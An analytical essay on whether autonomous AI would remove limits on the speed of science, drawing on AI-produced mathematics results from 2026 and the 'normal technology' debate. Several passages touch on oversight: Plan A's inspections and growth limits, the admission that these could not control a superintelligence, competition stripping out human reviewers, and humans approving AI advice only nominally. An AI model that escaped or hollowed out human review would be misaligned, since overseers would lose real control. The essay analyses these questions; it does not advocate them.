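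Under Plan A, the two governments track nearly all advanced chips and inspect each other's data centres. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at about the level of the best human experts. They also confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and limit the growth of robots and computing power to fourfold a year. Unlike the zones in *AI 2027*, which free industry from rules, these zones exist partly so that every government can watch what happens inside.

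Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons for rules that restrict growth to protect people. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, and China might feel forced into an arms race. Technology for curing cancer could also help someone make a biological weapon.

Fourfold growth a year is still extremely fast, but the limit would make a large difference. In the earlier example, the number of robots first doubles in a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. Growth would reach the limit after three years. After six years there would be about 500 times as many robots as at the start, instead of 260,000 times as many. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a tighter limit of one doubling a year, which would allow only a 64-fold increase over the same six years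 if it applied to robots.

Some critics doubt that the public would tolerate even this much growth. Faster, Please! considers the scenario's economics absurd, partly because it thinks a backlash would be certain. It cites Rhode Island's recent decision to regulate self-checkouts to guarantee jobs. A rule about supermarkets is weak evidence of how people would react to enormous wealth, and Plan A would give everyone a share. But the rule shows that governments sometimes protect jobs from machines far less disruptive than a robot workforce.

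Plan A weakens the strongest version of the claim that autonomous AI would remove the limits on the speed of science. If two governments could hold back robots and AI for a decade, highly capable AI would not remove institutional limits automatically. The outcome would depend on what governments chose to do and when.

The AI Futures Project can reply that the timing explains the difference. Governments in Plan A act before anyone has built superintelligence, and Alexander accepts that the plan's safeguards would not control a true superintelligence. So institutions might be able to stop companies from building an AI that could overpower them, even if they could not restrain it once it was built. This position is consistent, but it means that AI would remove institutional limits only if governments let companies build such an AI. The group thinks governments probably will, since it puts the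 chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5–20%.

Kokotajlo also expects people to slow progress in a world full of expert-level AI. He told Rodriguez that AIs thinking 100 times as fast as humans would not produce centuries of social progress in a year, because "social progress is limited by the humans who are only thinking at 1x speed". He expected the pace to be somewhere between human and AI speed, because AI assistants would help people keep up.

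Forecasters who expect fast progress also don't think science has to escape these limits to be very fast. Alexander expects Plan A to bring a cure for cancer by 2035, with the inspections and the limits on growth in place. Meeting that date would still require much faster trials, because at today's median of ten years from first human trial to approval, a drug approved in 2035 would have entered trials in 2025.

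## What mathematics shows about AI research without laboratories or regulators

Mathematical research needs no patients, instruments or permits, so it is the nearest thing to a test of science without laboratories or regulators. If those limits slow AI down in other fields, AI research in mathematics should be very fast. In 2026 AI found new results much faster than people could read them. Most of the steps that were still slow involved people.

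### 722 manuscripts in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solve or make progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. The model worked with very little human direction. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot.

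OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on only about 9% of them. If the failures used as much computing as the successes, each success took about 32 hours of thinking. That is still very cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all the solutions in an earlier batch of ten results, from August, at roughly $2,000.

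But the model was not yet an autonomous researcher, because people gave it its problems and decided what to publish. In August they also helped write the papers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post (2026) in June that when he solves a problem it is part of a larger programme, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas". Later models may be better at pursuing broader agendas, but a list of 4,000 ready-made problems doesn't test that ability.

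The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. The withdrawn share, 0.4%, is not the error rate, because nobody could have read the other 719 manuscripts properly in a day.

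About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs. These proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so it would reject an argument broken by a sign error. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. The other 400 or so papers needed a referee to check the argument itself.

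### Why search and checking go so fast

Suppose an airline lets each airport have direct flights to at most three others, and wants every journey to take at most two flights. The airline can serve at most ten airports, because passengers at any one of them can reach at most three others directly, and each of those three leads to at most two more, which makes 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. There is a network of ten airports that meets both conditions.

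This is a small case of the degree–diameter problem, in which the aim is to fit as many points as possible into a network with a given degree and diameter. The degree is the largest number of links at any point, and the diameter is the largest number of steps needed to get between any two points. Nobody knows the maximum for most larger cases, so mathematicians keep a public table of the largest networks found so far for 126 combinations of degree and diameter.

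DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in the table's update log between the start of 2026 and 7 October, or about one every day and a half. They were spread across 80 of the 126 entries. Each entry holds only one record, so larger networks had already replaced 112 of the 192. The increase coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted systems, but DeBardeleben warns that the log is incomplete for earlier years and doesn't establish that AI was the cause.

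The records can be broken this quickly because new ones are easy to check. A computer starts at one point, lists every point within one step, then within two, and so on, and repeats this from every other point. For a network of 10,000 points with ten links each, that takes roughly a billion simple operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Nobody has to trust the program that found the network, or understand how it did so.

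AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines search with checking. AI models write many candidate programs, an automatic test scores them, and the system uses the best ones as the starting point for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that no one had improved on for 56 years.

As DeBardeleben explains, the advantage comes from keeping the search and the test in the same medium, so each result can feed straight into the next attempt. If a round takes a minute, a computer can run 1,440 in a day, each building on the last. In the Ginkgo experiment, where GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins, incubation alone took 20 hours per round. Mathematics can therefore gain from shorter rounds as well as more tests per round, while adding robots to a laboratory may only increase the number of tests per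 round.

A bad candidate also wastes only a little electricity, so an AI that fails nine times out of ten can be very useful if a reliable test rejects the failures.

Many problems have no test as simple as counting steps in a network. Anyone can check a larger network, but showing that no larger one exists requires a proof. Lean can check such proofs automatically. OpenAI's agents had access to Lean while working on some of the company's earlier results, so they could find out whether an argument held without asking a mathematician.

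### Refereeing, understanding and credit

The strain on refereeing is easiest to measure in theoretical computer science, which is close to pure mathematics. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. For 2027, the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. Even with those rules, STOC lists 1,665 papers. That is about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members, compared with about eight each if there had been 800.

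The STOC committee is concerned that AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them. Each person may now be an author on at most five papers, and every listed author must be human. Authors may use AI, and so may reviewers if the authors consent. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The conference could therefore reject a paper with a correct and important theorem because none of its authors can explain it.

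The video is a sensible test of whether a speaker will be worth listening to, but it adds to the material that reviewers could look at. Watching all 1,665 videos would take between 555 and 833 hours, though reviewers don't have to watch any. STOC allows 13 weeks for decisions, more than 700 times as long as three hours. But the wait delays recognition more than research, because authors must post their papers publicly before the deadline and other researchers can use a result while the committee is still considering it.

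Understanding a result takes longer than refereeing it. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, contains a declaration by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

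The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI company can announce a solution and move on to the next problem before anyone has done this work. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers will destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. That would be another case of production outpacing progress, this time in a field without laboratories. Thang Luong, who works on AI for mathematics at Google DeepMind, similarly worries about "proof indigestion", in which AI makes breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

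The medallists also say that rushed announcements leave no time to cite earlier work properly, which raises questions of plagiarism. OpenAI has promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases, and will pay for workshops on understanding major AI results. There is no agreement on who counts as the author of such a result. STOC accepts only human authors, but Quanta Magazine reported in November that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic names its model Claude as the author.

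### Limits on science or on people?

These delays would barely slow discovery if AI could carry on without waiting for people to catch up. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, comes close to this view in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen thinks mathematicians can build on a machine's proof in the same way if a computer has verified it.

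An AI could build on a new result immediately. The three withdrawn papers suggest that this has begun, since two of them relied on the third and OpenAI released all three together. Some AI results built on others before the wider mathematical community had read any of them. On this view, STOC's rules determine who speaks at a conference but don't affect whether the theorems are true.

The same three papers also show the danger, because one wrong sign invalidated all of them. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, warn that machines can produce false results faster than people can evaluate them, and that other researchers and future AI models may then learn from the errors. That would limit science itself, but in mathematics the limit looks temporary, because AI can translate more of its proofs into Lean, and OpenAI says it will add more Lean proofs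 as they become available.

Jimenez and colleagues, who want AI scientists to succeed, also have a deeper reason for valuing human understanding: "We do science in order to understand nature." If that is the purpose, a theorem that nobody understands is unfinished work, and the pace at which people learn limits science by definition. AI tutors and better explanations might help people learn faster, but not as fast as AI finds proofs.

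Not all mathematicians share this view of the purpose of mathematics. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, to those for whom the reverse is true. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he didn't want to tell the problem-solvers, among whom he counts himself, that their attitude was wrong.

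He does accept that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The gaps between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are both 6. He found a similar pattern for every power. This didn't prove the theorem, but years later it helped him understand polynomials. If children stop trying such problems because AI has solved them, they will lose something valuable. Discovery will slow down only if it still depends on people who learned this way.

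A generation of badly trained mathematicians may eventually hold AI back if people remain better than AI at choosing what to work on. Alex Davies, also of Google DeepMind, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work out what they mean and which questions to pursue next. If AI also learns to choose good questions, poor training would not hold it back. The October results can't settle whether AI will learn this, because OpenAI supplied the questions.

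The profession also causes some of the congestion itself. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have always rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. He writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Universities could change those rewards without waiting for better AI.

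The answer depends partly on what science is for. The slow steps of 2026 mostly limit human participation if the aim is to establish which statements are true, but they limit science itself if the aim is for people to understand mathematics.

### What carries over to laboratory science

Research inside AI companies lies between mathematics and laboratory science, because it mostly needs no patients or outside approval but does need computing power for experiments. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Even if all the company's research consisted of such tasks and AI did its 46% instantly, the work would go less than twice as fast. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant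 speed-up in its AI progress, though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, so the company's account is not entirely clear. Neither company's report shows progress nearly as fast as that in the degree–diameter table.

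Mathematics supports part of the fast view by showing that AI can do original research with little direction, and that such research can go extremely fast when there are no physical limits. The computer-based parts of laboratory science, such as theory, simulation and data analysis, could plausibly speed up in a similar way. But mathematics never had physical or regulatory limits, so AI's success there is no evidence that autonomous AI could remove them from chemistry or medicine.

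Laboratories also can't make as many failed attempts. OpenAI's model could try 4,000 problems and make progress on 9% because each attempt used few resources. If each attempt had needed a day on a scientific instrument, a laboratory with one instrument would have taken about eleven years. A hundred instruments would cut that to 40 days if somebody could build them and the attempts didn't depend on one another.

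Luong calls mathematics "an accelerated testbed for the rest of science", and some of its ways of checking results may well carry over to other fields. An AI could verify the statistics in a drug trial or prove that the analysis software works as intended. But Lean can only check what follows from the assumptions, and no one can deduce from assumptions alone whether a drug prevents strokes.

Reviewers could be more overloaded in laboratory science than in mathematics. A mathematician who doubts an AI's theorem can ask for a proof in Lean and have a computer check it, but a biologist may have to repeat the experiment behind an AI's finding, which takes laboratory time away from new experiments.

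## Whether the disagreement is really about autonomy

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk. It grew out of a two-day workshop where some of the authors looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, AI will no longer be a normal technology after that.

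The essay describes a "normal" period for research, in which AI remains mostly a tool that can't work alone for long. When AI becomes able to do a task, the people who did it move to another, and something else becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up but not dramatically. Strong AGI, or "humans in the cloud", would end this period.

The disagreement may really be about autonomy, since the camps seem to differ mainly about when sufficiently autonomous AI will exist. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast normal technology with the idea of AI as "a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity" in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which makes autonomy look like the dividing line.

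But "not normal" is a vague thing to agree on. The joint essay doesn't estimate how long a clinical trial would take in a world with strong AGI. Two people could both expect an unrecognisable economy and still disagree about whether a new drug would take one year or eight.

### Several abilities in one definition

The definition of strong AGI combines autonomy with learning, speed and low cost, and these would affect science in different ways. Imagine four systems that each have everything in the definition except one ability:

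| Missing ability | What is left | Likely effect on science |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A brilliant adviser that waits for approval | Thinking gets much faster, but decisions still wait for people |
| Learning | A system that runs familiar work unattended | Routine experiments speed up, but new methods still depend on people |
| Speed | Millions of tireless researchers who think at human pace | Many more projects, most of them not much shorter |
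| Low cost | A few excellent researchers who cost as much as people | Little change overall |

When the camps explain why strong AGI would not be normal, they mainly point to learning. Today, people can move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. Strong AGI would be better than people at moving to new tasks, so people would have none left to move to. An AI that learned this well but asked for approval before each new task would still displace them.

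Autonomy without the other abilities has had much smaller effects. The robot Adam ran its own experiments in 2009, but only in one narrow area, and most of biology did not change. In a more recent Google demonstration, a few dozen AI agents built an operating system for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, criticise the company for not explaining what counted as human intervention. The "single prompt" that started the work was thousands of lines long, and simple operating systems are common student projects. Rabanser and colleagues still accept that the demonstration adds to mounting evidence that agents can work alone, or nearly so, for very long periods on certain tasks.

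The abilities in the definition are arriving at different times. In 2025 both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By October 2026 an OpenAI model had produced hundreds of new mathematical results, although people had chosen the problems. The *AI 2027* team allow for something like this in a footnote to the joint essay, where they write that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if there is a long gap between AI matching top humans at many jobs and matching them at nearly all. Whether strong AGI exists is therefore a poor guide to the speed of science in general. Mathematics has already changed a great deal, while clinical trials take about as long as before.

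### When strong AGI would count as having arrived

The two camps also mean different things by strong AGI. In *AI 2027*, it is a system that a company could build mostly inside its own data centres and then use on the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a property of a system and its environment together, and expect building it to require a long feedback loop with the real world.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay on AI Snake Oil, that whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They think that society shouldn't and won't, and that AI will therefore be unable to do the researcher's job however capable it becomes. They call it a category error to test a system in isolation and ask whether it outperforms people at their work.

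If that is right, an AI that outperformed medical researchers would already have permission to experiment on patients. Saying that strong AGI would not be normal then comes close to saying that institutional limits will be gone once institutions have lifted them. *AI 2027* could accept the same statement for a different reason, which is that the AI would be clever enough to get those limits lifted. The two sides can therefore agree on the statement and still disagree about whether cognitive ability is enough to remove institutional limits, the question that matters most for the removal claim. If OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, announced a system with every cognitive ability in the definition, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that strong AGI had not arrived because the system still lacked permission to act.

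The medical example proves less than they suggest. Human researchers also need approval for every trial, and they are still considered able to do medical research. An AI that wrote the application, waited for the committee and then ran the approved trial would be doing the same job under the same rules.

The essay is more useful where it separates an AI's capability from its power, much as ExxonMobil's framework separates capability from authority. An AI's power depends on what people let it do, so laboratory testing can't show how much power it will have.

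### Amodei's autonomous AI

Amodei's forecast counts more directly against the idea that everything depends on autonomy. As AI Snake Oil points out, his definition of powerful AI includes abilities such as ordering materials and directing experiments. He therefore assumes nearly all the autonomy that the fast view requires, yet expects science to go only about ten times as fast.

Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as an example of technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove bottlenecks. That seems unfair, since much of his essay is about what intelligence can't speed up.

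The AI Futures Project could reply that Amodei is imagining something like a very fast Nobel Prize winner, and that a true superintelligence would find shortcuts he hasn't thought of. That is reasonable, but it makes the disagreement about capability, because both AIs would be equally autonomous. *AI is not a normal technology*, by the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), similarly argues that the only dispute left in the whole debate is whether AI can keep acquiring abilities until it covers the full human range. The answer may well settle whether people will still have jobs, but it can't settle how fast medicine will advance. An AI with every human ability still couldn't get a three-month result in a week, because humans can't either.

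The participants disagree about what divides them. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that Scott Alexander's cruxes are quite different from theirs. For him, a great deal depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but they hardly discussed it in their original essay.

*Lab vs. Life*, from another newsletter, Second Thoughts, gives a better summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, reducing it to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of past technologies. The choice is to keep people in the loop even when it is tempting to remove them. On this reading, autonomy is separate from capability and is partly a decision. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) takes the same approach, describing full automation as one direction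 AI development could take and teams of people and AI models as another.

### An equally capable AI that only gives advice

One way to find out how much autonomy matters is to compare two equally able AIs, only one of which acts on its own conclusions. The one that doesn't might resemble Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic system that would predict and explain but not pursue goals in the world (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

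They divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the actions available to a system). Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and its only actions would be to answer questions with probabilities. It could still take part in research, through a repeating cycle:

1. The AI generates competing theories and weights each one by how simple it is and how well it fits the data.
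2. It proposes experiments that are likely to reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right.
3. People carry out the experiments or simulate them.
4. The results join the data, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a battery's failure has four equally likely explanations. A test that would come out positive under two of them and negative under the other two always eliminates two. A test that would come out positive under only one has a three in four chance of eliminating just that one, so it leaves an average of 2.5 explanations instead of two. Scientist AI and an equally capable agent would both favour the first test, so they would need about the same number of rounds of experiments, and the agent's independence would save time between rounds.

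Autonomy would also be easy to add to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn it into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding the results back in. Bengio has since started designing an agentic version. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, he acknowledged that the world is demanding and building agents. The same predictor could therefore be an adviser or an autonomous researcher, depending on whether a person or a program acts on its answers.

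Bengio's critics doubt that the two AIs would be equal. Wiblin reports that some expect the approach to be less sound in practice than in theory, and think it could arrive too late because frontier AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match. If so, people who insisted on a non-agentic system would have to use a weaker one or wait, and waiting several years could delay them far more than human approval would.

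Other critics question whether Scientist AI would be safe. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, argues that the differences between Scientist AI and systems trained by reward disappear at high levels of ability. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the system would have the same alignment failures as agents. These objections concern speed only indirectly. If they are right, people would have to check the AI's advice more carefully, which would take longer.

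### What a month of human reviews would cost

Hebenstreit and colleagues' hypothetical 36-month project gives a rough idea of how much human approval would slow research. With AI thinking 100 times as fast as people and robots working 25 times as fast, the project would take 3.6 months, three of which are fixed. If people had to approve ten decisions along the way and took three days over each, the reviews would add a month. The project would then take 4.6 months, and the speed-up would fall from tenfold to 7.8-fold.

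The same month of reviews matters much less if the biology is slow. Another 36-month project might involve 15 months of thinking and 21 months of laboratory work, including 18 months of waiting for animals to age. The AI cuts the thinking to less than five days and the other three months of laboratory work to less than four days, but the animals still need 18 months to age. The project takes 18.3 months without reviews and 19.3 months with them.

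The table adds a project that involves only thinking, and shows what would happen if people also did the laboratory work at today's speed.

| | Thinking only | 3 fixed months | 18 fixed months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes every decision and runs the robots | 0.4 months (100×) | 3.6 months (10×) | 18.3 months (2.0×) |
| The same, plus a month of human reviews | 1.4 months (26×) | 4.6 months (7.8×) | 19.3 months (1.9×) |
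| The same reviews, but people do the laboratory work | 1.4 months (26×) | 13.2 months (2.7×) | 22.2 months (1.6×) |

Autonomy speeds up research most when the physical processes involved take little time. Removing the reviewers makes the thinking-only project nearly four times as fast, but shortens the ageing study by only about 5%. This helps explain why Cotra emphasizes AI taking over management and approval inside AI companies, where the speed of experiments depends on computers rather than animals. The same change would do little to shorten a year-long drug trial.

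In both laboratory projects, using robots for manual work saves more time than removing human approval. When three months are fixed, robots save almost nine months and removing approval saves one. The robots don't need any independence to do this, since they can follow a protocol that a person has approved.

The reviews could delay the work even less, because people can review the next experiment while the current one is running. If the AI prepared a plan for each likely result, all ten reviews might fit into the 18 months of waiting. Reviews can also save time by catching mistakes. If the 18 months consisted of three six-month experiments, preventing one failed experiment would save six times as much time as the reviews took.

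### More reviews, or none

Someone who thinks autonomy is crucial could object that ten reviews is far too few. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people reaches new decisions much sooner, and may change its plans after every experiment. If people had to approve 100 decisions, at three days each, the reviews would take ten months. The project with three fixed months would then take 13.6 months, and its speed-up would fall to 2.6 times. The ageing study would take 28.3 months, a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

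This is a good argument against having people approve every step, but they could still keep control by approving a plan for 100 experiments at once, with limits on spending and dangerous materials. Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate was above a threshold. People could set the threshold in advance, so routine decisions wouldn't have to wait for them. The law might still require a committee to approve a trial.

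Competition could instead remove the reviews. Bengio and colleagues argue that rivalry between companies and countries already favours more autonomous AI. If each project had three fixed months, a laboratory without reviewers could finish about 17 projects in a row in five years, while one with reviewers would finish 13. If each had 18 fixed months, neither laboratory would finish more than three. So the pressure to remove reviewers would be strongest in quick fields, where removing them would add the most projects.

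In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong incentives in the other direction, because poorly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes, and they want regulation to strengthen those incentives where necessary. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on how much harm errors do. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said that AI tools that write research reports are more useful than agents that go shopping because a bad report only wastes some reading time, while a bad purchase costs money. Human approval may therefore disappear first in software and mathematics, where tests are fast and most mistakes do little harm, and last in medicine.

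People could also keep approving decisions without being able to refuse. Cotra described companies whose human chief executives are in charge only "on paper" and have to follow their AI's advice because every competitor does. Narayanan told her that the world was definitely heading that way, though gradually over decades, and that he wasn't sure it was a safety risk (Cotra and Narayanan). The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* responds that an AI able to give such advice would be AGI or very close to it, even if it only answered questions. In a laboratory, the equivalent would be a scientist who approves each experiment within minutes because they can no longer judge whether the AI is right. The research would go almost as fast as if the AI had full autonomy.
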